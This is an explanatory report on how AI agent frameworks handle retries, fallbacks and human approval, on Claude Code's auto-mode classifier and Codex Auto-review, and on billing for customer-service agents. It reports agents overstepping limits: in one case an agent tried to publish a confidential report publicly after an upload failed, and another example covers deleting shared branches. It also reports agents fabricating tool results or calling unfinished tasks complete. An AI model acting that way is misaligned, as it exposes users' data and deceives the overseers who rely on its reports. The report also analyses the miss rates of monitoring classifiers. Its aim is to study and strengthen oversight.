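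A 2019 regulation already gives the European Union a general framework. Long-distance deliveries usually fall into its "specific" category, in which a company submits a risk assessment and a national authority decides whether to authorise the flights. Companies can skip this step for some simpler operations if they meet the EU's standard conditions, but these allow each pilot only one drone at a time. Under an individual authorisation, the number of drones per pilot depends on the risk assessment, much as it would in the United States.

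The main difference from Part 108 is that the EU regulation requires the operator to name a remote pilot for each flight, who must end the flight if continuing could endanger others. It makes an exception for autonomous flights, which it defines as those in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, but the operator must then assign the pilot's duties in some other way. The EU requirements therefore depend explicitly on whether a person can intervene. Under Part 108, a coordinator with 30 drones and one with two would both count as able to intervene, provided the operator can show the workload is safe.

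## Retries and fallbacks in the software frameworks that run AI agents

Developers' tools make it much easier to retry a software agent's failed step than to ask a person about it, and the retry usually works. Developers have no physical reason to avoid asking. A drone that waits too long for an answer runs out of charge, but a software agent can wait for months because its operator can save its work and shut it down until somebody replies.

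Most developers build agents on a framework, a library of ready-made code that runs the agent's loop. In each round of the loop, a language model chooses an action, and the framework carries it out by calling a tool, such as a payment service or a file store, then returns the result to the model. Two such frameworks are OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph, from the company LangChain, which represents an agent as a graph of steps called nodes. Some developers also run agents on Temporal, a general service that keeps long-running programs going through crashes.

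### What it takes to ask a person

In all three products, a check-in goes through the same stages:

1. Save the agent's state. In LangGraph, the developer calls a function named "interrupt" where the agent should stop. According to LangChain, this also requires a checkpointer, which writes the state to storage, and an identifier for finding that state again. In the Agents SDK, the developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model tries to use the tool, the run stops and returns a state that the developer's application can store, as OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains.
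2. Notify someone. The developer has to build this part, whether it is an email, a chat message or a page with an approve button. The example agent in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* merely prints its request in a terminal window.
3. Wait. The saved agent uses no computing power in the meantime.
4. Resume without repeating side effects, meaning changes the agent has already made in the outside world.

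When a person answers a question that paused an agent, LangGraph reruns the whole node from its beginning instead of continuing from the line where it stopped. If a node charges a customer's card and then asks a person whether to send a gift receipt, it charges the card again after the person answers. LangChain therefore advises developers to put side effects after the question or in a separate node.

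Prices, stock levels and policies may also change during a long wait, so LangChain recommends reading them again before acting. If the price of an order changes after a manager approves it, the approval may not cover the new price.

### When nobody answers

Frameworks differ in how long they wait for human approval. Cloudflare's tools for building agents include one type of approval that can stay open for months or years and another that expires at a time the developer sets.

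| Product | If nobody answers |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | The agent waits indefinitely. |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The run stays paused until the application approves or rejects the action. |
| Temporal's example agent | After five minutes, the run ends as timed out and the agent cancels the action. |
| Cloudflare's long-running approvals | The task can stay on hold for months or longer. |

None of these carries out the action without an answer. OpenAI advises agents doing cybersecurity work to "fail closed", refusing the action if the review times out or the reviewer is unavailable. This prevents unapproved harm, and a paused program does not block traffic the way a Waymo car stopped at a dark junction does.

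The person who needed the action still loses out. If a refund waits forever for a signature, the customer never gets the money, even though nobody decided to refuse it. LangGraph's pauses also bypass its retry policies and error handlers, so an unread question triggers no alert unless the developer builds one. Temporal's example at least ends the run with a recorded result. Its five-minute limit is too short for an approver who is at lunch, but developers can change it.

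An operator could instead have the agent proceed when time runs out. The check-in would then only give people a chance to object, and the agent would have the most freedom when the approvers were busiest. Passing the question to a second approver, which Temporal suggests as an extension, keeps the requirement for authorisation but takes more staff.

### What it takes to retry

A retry policy detects an error, waits and tries again, with a longer wait after each failure. In LangGraph, a developer adds a retry policy to a node with one setting. Long and Runkle (2026), in *Fault Tolerance in LangGraph*, estimate that this setting replaces about 25 lines of code. Temporal by default retries failed activities, its term for steps such as calls to outside services. The defaults come from LangChain's *Fault tolerance*, its description of its separate tool-retry component, and Temporal's documentation.

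| | LangGraph nodes | LangChain tool calls | Temporal activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, including the first | 3 | 3 | Unlimited |
| First wait | 0.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| Each later wait | Doubles | Doubles | Doubles |
| Longest wait | 128 seconds | 60 seconds | 100 seconds |
| After the last attempt | An error handler runs, if the developer wrote one; otherwise the run fails | The model receives the error message | There is no last attempt |

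The growing waits between retries give a failing service time to recover. The two LangChain components also vary each wait at random, so that thousands of agents that failed together do not all retry at the same moment.

By default, LangGraph does not retry errors that usually come from programming mistakes. For requests made with common web libraries, it retries only when the server returns a server-side error. This is sensible because a badly formed request will fail again if repeated.

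Three attempts in LangGraph include only about 1.5 seconds of waiting, so all three can fail during a ten-second outage. Temporal keeps retrying long enough to outlast almost any outage, but it will also retry a permanent fault about 870 times a day. Temporal therefore recommends limiting the total time and reporting permanent failures instead of retrying them. Temporal's *Fixed Count of Retries* limits a payment to three attempts, after which the program can alert staff, undo earlier steps or escalate to a person.

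### How retries empty the queue

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time. All 20 succeed in

0.95²⁰ = 36%

of runs. If the agent asks a person about every failure, 10,000 runs produce about 10,000 questions, or one per run.

With three independent attempts, a step fails only if all three do, which happens 0.05³ of the time, or once in 8,000. The share of runs that finish is then

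(1 − 0.05³)²⁰ = 99.75%.

The 10,000 runs now produce about 25 questions. At five minutes each, answering them takes about two hours instead of 833. This removes very little oversight, because a person told that a server was briefly busy would usually have told the agent to try again.

But attempts are not always independent, because some faults persist, such as an expired password or a deleted file. Suppose that one step in a hundred also has a fault of this kind. About 18% of 20-step runs (1 − 0.99²⁰) would then still fail. Raising the limit from three attempts to ten would rescue only about 20 more runs in 10,000.

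About 1,800 of the 10,000 runs therefore still need something other than a retry, nearly all because of a persistent fault. A person could help most with these runs, for instance by noticing that somebody had deleted the file on purpose. But there are enough of them to give the operator a reason to automate them. Once the operator adds a fallback to handle them, almost no run reaches a person.

### Errors that look like success

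A retry starts only when the software registers an error. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns "200 OK", the web's code for success, with the text "Service under maintenance". In *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), a service returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent presents them as "the records". Neither case triggers a retry, a fallback or an alert to a person.

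The model might still notice the problem. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, deliberately broke tools while six models did tasks such as booking travel and managing files. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, partly because the test environments produce ordinary errors. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

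In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents warned about a suspect number still reported it in 64.4% of runs. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. By contrast, Kraishan found that telling agents to check every result did not improve detection. These findings suggest that allowing agents to leave a question unanswered helps more than reminding them to be careful.

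Developers often don't give that permission. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) audited nine prompts from production frameworks and found that none told the agent what to do when a tool fails. Agents made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that named a failure state reduced this roughly tenfold. The sentence also made agents leave a fixed marker in their answers, so an operator's software can find those answers and escalate them to a person.

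### Paying twice

A payment service may take a customer's money and lose its connection before confirming. The agent receives an error, tries again and charges the customer twice.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with the payment request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service does not charge again. LangChain warns that the program must store the key before the payment step begins. If the step generates its own key and then fails, the retry generates a new one, and the service treats the request as a new payment. LangChain also advises treating a missing confirmation as "unknown" and checking the payment's status with the service.

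Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, simulated such faults in two office tasks, activating a customer account and recording an invoice. Agents that retried without checking whether the action had already taken effect repeated a side effect in 20–76% of runs, depending on the task and how often faults occurred. For agents that checked first and used idempotency keys, the rate was 0–20%. Each percentage is based on only 25 runs.

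In a separate test on the account task, agents that checked but never retried finished about 80% of runs correctly, compared with 72% for agents that checked and retried if necessary. The difference is too small to show that retrying does harm, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from checking. A person who looked at the account before pressing "pay again" would have made the same check, but a person can tire of checking, while software can do it at every retry.

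### A different route to the same goal

A retry policy repeats the same action, but when LangChain's tool retries run out, the default setting passes the error to the model, which may do something else. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave six open models a temporary error for which the right response was to repeat the call. Five of the models did so in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, but larger models can also respond differently.

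That freedom is often useful because a developer cannot write code for every possible failure, and a model may find a file that has moved or correct a misspelled name. Woo and colleagues also tested notes that described the failed call and suggested whether to repeat it, change it or stop. On one benchmark, the notes raised the success rate after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones, but they made no measurable difference on a second benchmark.

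A fallback can be dangerous because the new route may lack a protection that the old one had. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which the agent, Claude, tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next.

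The original route kept the report inside the company, so nobody had to state that as a condition. Claude's new route still served the goal of sharing the report, but it no longer met that unstated condition. A retry policy would have tried the same internal drive again, and the worst likely result would have been another failed upload.

A developer can also write the fallback in advance. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends chains of alternatives that may end in a manual process. Long and Runkle give the example of an agent that reserves a seat on a flight, charges the passenger and issues a ticket. If one step keeps failing, a fixed routine voids the ticket, refunds the payment and releases the seat.

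Anyone can read this routine before the agent books a flight, and reading it reveals a mistake. Long and Runkle explain that the routine should also undo the step that failed, because that step may have taken effect. But their sample code records a failed payment as "FAILED:process_payment", while the refund routine checks for "process_payment", so a passenger whose payment went through without a confirmation would not get a refund. A tester could also find this mistake by simulating one lost confirmation.

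An agent improvises a fallback only after something fails, so the operator cannot review it in advance. The fallback depends on the wording of the error, the tools the agent can reach and the conversation so far, so a harmless fallback in a test does not guarantee a harmless one next time. The operator can still review the agent's permissions beforehand. Without access to the public site, Claude could not have published the report there by any route.

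Reviewing a fallback in advance gives the operator a chance to find mistakes before they hurt anyone, but it does not make the fallback safe, as Cruise's pre-programmed pullover demonstrated. A reasonable compromise is to let the model choose among reviewed fallbacks and require a person's approval for anything else, especially a new recipient or destination.

### What the operator no longer sees

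Temporal tells developers that after a successful retry their program will resume "as if the failure never occurred". This simplifies programs but makes failures easier to miss. To avoid clutter, Temporal adds the start of an activity to its event history only once the activity has succeeded or failed for good. Until then, anyone who wants to know the number of attempts has to look it up separately.

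Suppose the chance of failure per attempt doubles from 5% to 10% in the 20-step example without persistent faults. The share of runs that finish falls only from 99.75% to 98.0%, which an operator could easily overlook. The average number of retries per run rises from about 1.05 to 2.2, which an operator who tracks retries is much more likely to notice. Temporal's *Error Handling & Retry Patterns* recommends automatic alerts for long-running retries, and LangChain's *RetryPolicy* for JavaScript logs a warning at each retry by default.

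An operator that no longer hears about failures through check-ins needs at least these records:

- **Retry counts**, broken down by tool and type of error. They reveal a service that is getting worse or a fault that many agents share.
- **Fallback use**, including what failed, what the agent did instead, and whether a developer wrote the fallback or the model improvised it. For the failed upload, the important entry would be the change from a private destination to a public one.
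- **Abandoned goals**, such as expired approvals, runs that ended without a result and answers that omit part of the request. These are the hardest to count because an agent may report an unfinished task as complete. Strands Agents' *Failure Communication Evaluator* uses a second model to judge whether an agent told its user about a failed tool.

Some operators already treat such records as a condition for giving agents more freedom. Evan Magnussen of the healthcare technology company Garner Health said that letting every employee build their own workflows without telemetry (automatic records of what the agents do) "would be very dangerous" (Vorwerck, 2026). *Running auto mode in production*, the source of the quote, is a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, so it does not measure how often failures go unnoticed.

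Operators rarely publish their logs, so there is little independent evidence from deployed agents, and most researchers break tools on purpose in test environments instead. Woo and colleagues surveyed the failure-handling features of several frameworks in October 2026 and found no controlled evaluation of those features. An operator therefore has to learn from its own records whether its retries and fallbacks work.

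The operator can review a random sample of the runs that end in a fallback. In the example with persistent faults, about 1,800 of 10,000 runs end this way. Reviewing all of them at five minutes each would take 150 hours, while reviewing a random 5% would take seven and a half. The sample would reveal common problems and restore much of what the operator used to learn from check-ins. The review would come too late to stop a harmful act such as publishing a confidential report, so actions like that still need a check before the agent carries them out.

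## Approval prompts in coding agents: from asking the user to asking a classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to stop and ask for the user's approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* described this default in March 2026, when Anthropic introduced an alternative called auto mode. In auto mode, a classifier judges the agent's actions, and the user hears about only some of the blocked ones. Auto mode went from an option to the usual setting in about eight months.

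| 2026 | Where auto mode applied |
|---|---|
| March | Team plans, as an option that an administrator had to approve |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October | Default for new sessions in most other Claude apps on the same plans |
| November | Default for Claude Code in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan |

Companies were the last to get auto mode as their default. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, from September, still listed manual mode as the starting point for Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *permission modes*, from November, lists auto mode instead, including for those who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, provided they have a recent version of the program. Users who had chosen another default keep it, and administrators can switch auto mode off. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration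 for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in manual mode.

### Users had already removed many of the prompts

In August, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

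Some standing rules are narrow, such as one that lets the agent run a project's tests. Others allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which will run whatever code the agent gives it. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had interpreter rules, which it considers nearly equivalent. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all users or only of those with rules, so the share of active users who had largely switched off the check on shell commands is between 24% and 48%.

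OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, allowed all commands beginning with "python".

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, a prompt had lacked the information the user needed to judge the command. The sample includes only cases of damage, so it cannot be used to estimate how often working without prompts causes damage.

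The 97% approval rate is little evidence of carelessness unless one also knows how many requests should have been refused. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it gets, yet it refused 90.3% of the dangerous actions in one of OpenAI's tests.

Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of individual actions but 39% of plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do before starting. This shows that users engage with some questions, though they may reject a perfectly safe plan because they want something else. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimated that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users reviewing a plan are deciding what to do, whereas a prompt about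 a command concerns how to do it, which they have mostly delegated. Plans are also easier to read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in use show a raw command on a single line, the least informative presentation it reviewed.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as installing software or reading sensitive files, without looking at it closely. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents approved without close review more often than those who had not, perhaps because they use agents in ways that expose them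 to more of both. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and they probably did not exaggerate their carelessness.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, argues that vendors should not treat repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work. Repeated approval therefore doesn't show that users wanted a machine to approve on their behalf.

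### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the current documentation describe the following sequence:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which may allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends rules that would allow almost any code to run, because the riskiest commands would otherwise never reach the classifier.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files inside the project without further checks. The user can review these edits later in the project's version history.
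3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages.
4. A fast first stage answers yes or no and errs towards blocking.
5. If the first stage objects, a slower second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.
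6. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer route. The user can see the block and approve the action for another try.
7. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Once the user approves an action, auto mode resumes.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. A human reviewer who reads a confident justification next to the command can still be misled by it.

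At launch, auto mode had more than 20 rules for blocking actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on code or services the user never mentioned, skip reviews, or disrupt other people's work. The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the action, and it must treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (disused parallel versions of the code), and the agent prepares to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

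The second stage makes auto mode less disruptive but also less safe. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But in 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share that the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

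The limit of 20 blocks explains why Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in exchange for fewer interruptions. At a false-block rate of 8.5%, false blocks alone would reach the limit after about 235 harmless actions, and the prompts would return. At 0.4%, that would take about 5,000 harmless actions. Users make a similar trade when they write a standing rule, but Anthropic's was far more favorable.

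Asking the user after repeated blocks is a good use of their attention, because the classifier has by then blocked several of the agent's actions and the user can clarify what they want. In an unattended run, nobody is there to ask. Claude Code originally ended such a run when it reached the limit on blocks. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. An overnight job can therefore finish the rest of its work, but its owner loses the clear signal of a stopped run.

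### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic's main evidence for auto mode is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research company. The testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

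The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed. Both therefore stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

People also caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands later in sessions, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Turan assumed a similar decline when simulating a tiring reviewer. Fatigue may not fully explain the decline, because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have included more people who were careless from the start.

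The testers probably caught fewer dangerous commands than they would at work. They had no project of their own to lose and may have assumed that the test environment contained nothing valuable, which would have given them little reason to read each command. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still catch only 41%.

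The classifier's 89% is also specific to this test. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, the kind the classifier's rules describe best. It has not published how many different commands it used. If the 1,053 sessions reused a few dozen commands, the study measured people's attention well but tested the classifier on only those few dozen. The comparison also omits how often either reviewer would have stopped a harmless command.

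The experiment therefore strongly supports a narrow conclusion, that a typical person clicking through one-line prompts is a poor safeguard. It did not test better prompts or fewer of them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to let through four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo an action. Either idea might raise the catch rate, especially if the user got five prompts a day instead of a hundred.

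### Real sessions and the extra output

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

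Auto mode was optional at the time, so these users chose their mode rather than being randomly assigned to one. Those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or may have saved it for safer work. Anthropic advises manual review for high-stakes changes, and following that advice would put more of the dangerous work into the manual group.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. For example, with invented numbers, 63 sessions with serious harm in each mode would give rates of 6.3% and 2.4% if the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions. Anthropic has not published the number of flagged sessions in either group. The comparison could also understate auto mode's advantage, because auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives the agent more opportunities to do damage. The comparison agrees with the experiment's result but adds little evidence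 for it.

The figure for extra output is also hard to interpret. Anthropic wrote that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users "ship about 25% more PRs". A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge changes into a project's code. Anthropic did not define "ship", so the number may count all the proposals users opened or only those their colleagues merged. It also gave no comparison group, and people who adopt a new mode early may already have been producing more.

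More proposals also mean more work for reviewers. At Adobe and at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents run in auto mode and hand finished pull requests to engineers. One Nuro engineer started an agent at 10 pm and found three proposals waiting after it stopped at 5 am. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Engineers still check the finished code, but not the commands that produced it, so their review will not reveal a command that copied a password or deleted a file elsewhere. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write, and only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions.

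### What independent tests found

Most of the favourable evidence comes from Anthropic, which earns money when its agents run for longer. The programmer Simon Willison accepted in August that a classifier is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic commissioned adversarial tests from outside firms and reported that auto mode resisted nearly all of the attacks. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of that result.

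Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) published the first independent evaluation of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, on 4 April, within weeks of the launch. They wrote 128 requests for routine system maintenance in which the goal was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the risk was not. Claude Code responded with 253 actions that changed something, and they compared auto mode's decisions on these actions with the decisions it should have made.

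Of the actions that auto mode should have stopped, 81.0% went ahead. Among the 160 actions that the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. According to BestHub's summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier used the same model at the time. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to Claude Sonnet 5 by default and given it more information about the user's projects, so the current version may do better.

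These rates do not contradict Anthropic's 17% or 11%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately made every request ambiguous, and most real requests probably carry less risk of misunderstanding. But vague requests are common in ordinary work, and "clean up old branches" is one of Anthropic's own examples. The test had no human reviewers, so it does not show that people would have done better, although users reviewing actions taken on their own vague requests would have the advantage of knowing what they meant.

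In a second test in October, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, gave agents 682 programming tasks in which carrying out the request would cause harm. With auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm, about a quarter less than the 19.7% when nothing checked the agent, but the agent also completed fewer tasks safely (44.0% instead of 57.4%). The researchers used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, and ran the unchecked agent through different software, so the result tests auto mode's rules and procedure more than the product people use. The researchers' own approver, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and judges the outcome, cut the share of tasks ending in harm to 10.0% within Claude Code.

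### What each check is worth

The decision rule from the first section converts these catch rates into dollar values. In that section's invented example, the expected loss from an unchecked action (q × L) is $5, so a check is worth $5 times its catch rate.

| Reviewer and test | Share caught | Worth of one check |
|---|---|---|
| Person, early in a session | 17% | $0.85 |
| Person, average of all testers | 13.6% | $0.68 |
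| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.25 |
| Classifier, same commands as the testers | 89% | $4.45 |
| Classifier, Anthropic's 52 real cases | 83% | $4.15 |
| Classifier, ambiguous requests by Ji and colleagues | 29.7% | $1.49 |

If asking a person costs 50 cents, as in the first section, it is worthwhile early in the session but not after 50 prompts. The classifier is worth more than the average tester even at its worst measured rate, and calling it should cost far less than a person's time. But the last row comes from harder cases than the testers faced, and a careful reviewer who caught half of those would be worth $2.50.

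Having both a person and the classifier review every action would gain very little. In the experiment, people caught six commands out of 1,053 that the classifier had allowed. At $5 per unchecked action, the person's review adds about three cents of value per prompt. On these figures, an operator that already has the classifier could not justify a prompt that costs 50 cents for each action, even if it bore the whole loss.

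The rule values each action separately, but auto mode also changes how many actions the agent takes. In this example, 100 of every million actions are harmful, and the average tester would let 86 of them through, compared with 11 for the classifier. If users respond to the missing prompts by having their agents take about eight times as many actions, the total harm returns to its original level. An output gain of 25% suggests that most users are far below that increase, though someone who runs four agents in parallel overnight could reach it.

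Until August, users on Anthropic's subscription plans paid for the classifier through their usage allowance. Anthropic then stopped charging them, so it now pays for the check while they bear most of the loss when the check fails. This gives users one less reason to switch the classifier off, but it also gives Anthropic the incentive described in the first section, to spend less on checking than its users would want. A widely reported disaster would hurt Anthropic's sales, which weakens that incentive.

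### What the sum leaves out

A user who approves an action authorises it, whereas a classifier can only estimate whether the user would have approved it. Some of Anthropic's customers still approve actions themselves when other people are affected. The Nuro engineer switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and a manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto, who told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens," checks each step by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure.

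Users also know things they never type. A developer may remember that the accounts department still uses a database labelled "old", or that a colleague is halfway through a change. The classifier receives the conversation and the project's instructions, so it cannot use such facts unless somebody has written them down. This is probably why 57% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted their agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. A prompt about a single command is a poor way to draw out this knowledge, but removing it also removes one chance for the user to notice a misunderstanding.

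The agent and the classifier may make the same mistake, because by default both are Claude models. Catalini and colleagues' warning about AI that checks similar AI applies here. Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier stops the agent from passing on a faulty argument, but it does not help if both models misread the user's request in the same way. Anthropic's tests measure the combined effect of such errors only for the kinds of cases they include.

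People were not an independent safeguard in the experiment either. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's decisions, they would have refused about 16 of those 116 instead of six. Commands that were hard for the classifier to catch seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

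### Codex asks only at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI introduced a similar replacement, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit the project's files but has no network access. It needs approval only for actions outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the new mode keeps these limits and changes only the reviewer of the approval requests, from the user to a separate agent.

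Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, in which a reviewing agent cut the number of user interruptions from 720 to three. Codex carried out 9,280 of the actions inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

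The sandbox is more dependable than the reviewer because it prevents an action from reaching the network whether or not any model recognises the danger. The reviewer has to judge only the 7% of actions that would leave the sandbox. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox that users can combine with auto mode, but Anthropic says it takes more work to set up and maintain.

The reviewing agent's 90.3% catch rate is close to the 89% that Anthropic reported for auto mode, but the two companies used different test cases, and OpenAI's were synthetic. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that Auto-review does not guarantee security and does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

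### Experienced users interrupt more

Users who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published a month before auto mode, compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns (the work Claude does between an instruction and its next stop) in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

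Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which beginners approve each step and experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since the most common reason for an interruption was to supply missing technical information or correct the agent. But 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which is not always a safety problem. Interruptions also come after the agent has started, so a user can often stop a mistaken approach that unfolds over ten minutes but is unlikely to stop a deletion that takes a second.

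The agent can also interrupt itself. In the same study, Claude stopped to ask for clarification on complex tasks more often than users interrupted it, and Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight. Auto mode makes them rarer. According to the current documentation, it encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on an answer. The classifier replaces prompts for permission to run commands, but it cannot replace questions about what the user wants. Nobody is watching during an overnight run, so a misunderstanding that the agent does not raise may last until morning.

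## Customer-service agents paid for each case no human handles

Users of coding agents often want fewer check-ins, but a customer with a wrong bill or a missing parcel asks the company's chatbot for a person. The company pays wages each time the customer reaches one, so many companies judge the chatbot by how rarely it hands over a case. Some vendors charge for each case that ends without a human.

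The usual measure is the containment rate, also called the deflection rate, which is the share of contacts that never reach staff. The handover rate is the share that do. Both are easy to calculate because the software logs every transfer, but neither distinguishes customers whose problems were solved from those who gave up. CX Foundation (2026), which writes about customer service, warns that customers have worse experiences when companies make these measures their strategy.

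### What Intercom counts as resolved

Intercom, a San Francisco software company, launched its customer-service agent Fin in 2023. Operators, the businesses that deploy Fin, pay $0.99 for each "outcome", at most once per conversation. The main outcome is a resolution, which Intercom counts when, after Fin's last answer, the customer either confirms that the answer was satisfactory or "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance".

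A case therefore counts as resolved when the customer leaves without replying. Intercom calls this an "assumed resolution" and confirms that it bills when a customer is frustrated with the answer and leaves. For operators that use Fin with another company's helpdesk software, the limit is 24 hours without a reply, according to Fin's pricing page.

| What happens | Charge in chat or email |
|---|---|
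| The customer thanks Fin for its answer | $0.99 |
| The customer leaves after an answer without replying | $0.99 |
| The customer leaves after a clarifying question | None |
| Fin hands over because the customer asks for a person or shows frustration | None |
| Fin completes a procedure that the operator designed to end with a person | $0.99 |
| The customer returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom deducts the earlier charge |

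Phone calls cost $1.99 per outcome. A call counts as resolved once the caller has asked a question and received one answer, even if the line then drops.

The clause that is hardest to defend lets Intercom charge for some customers who have already asked for a person. In Intercom's own helpdesk, an operator can have Fin collect details before the handover. If the customer then stops replying, Intercom still records a resolution and charges for it. It does not charge in this case when Fin runs on other companies' helpdesks.

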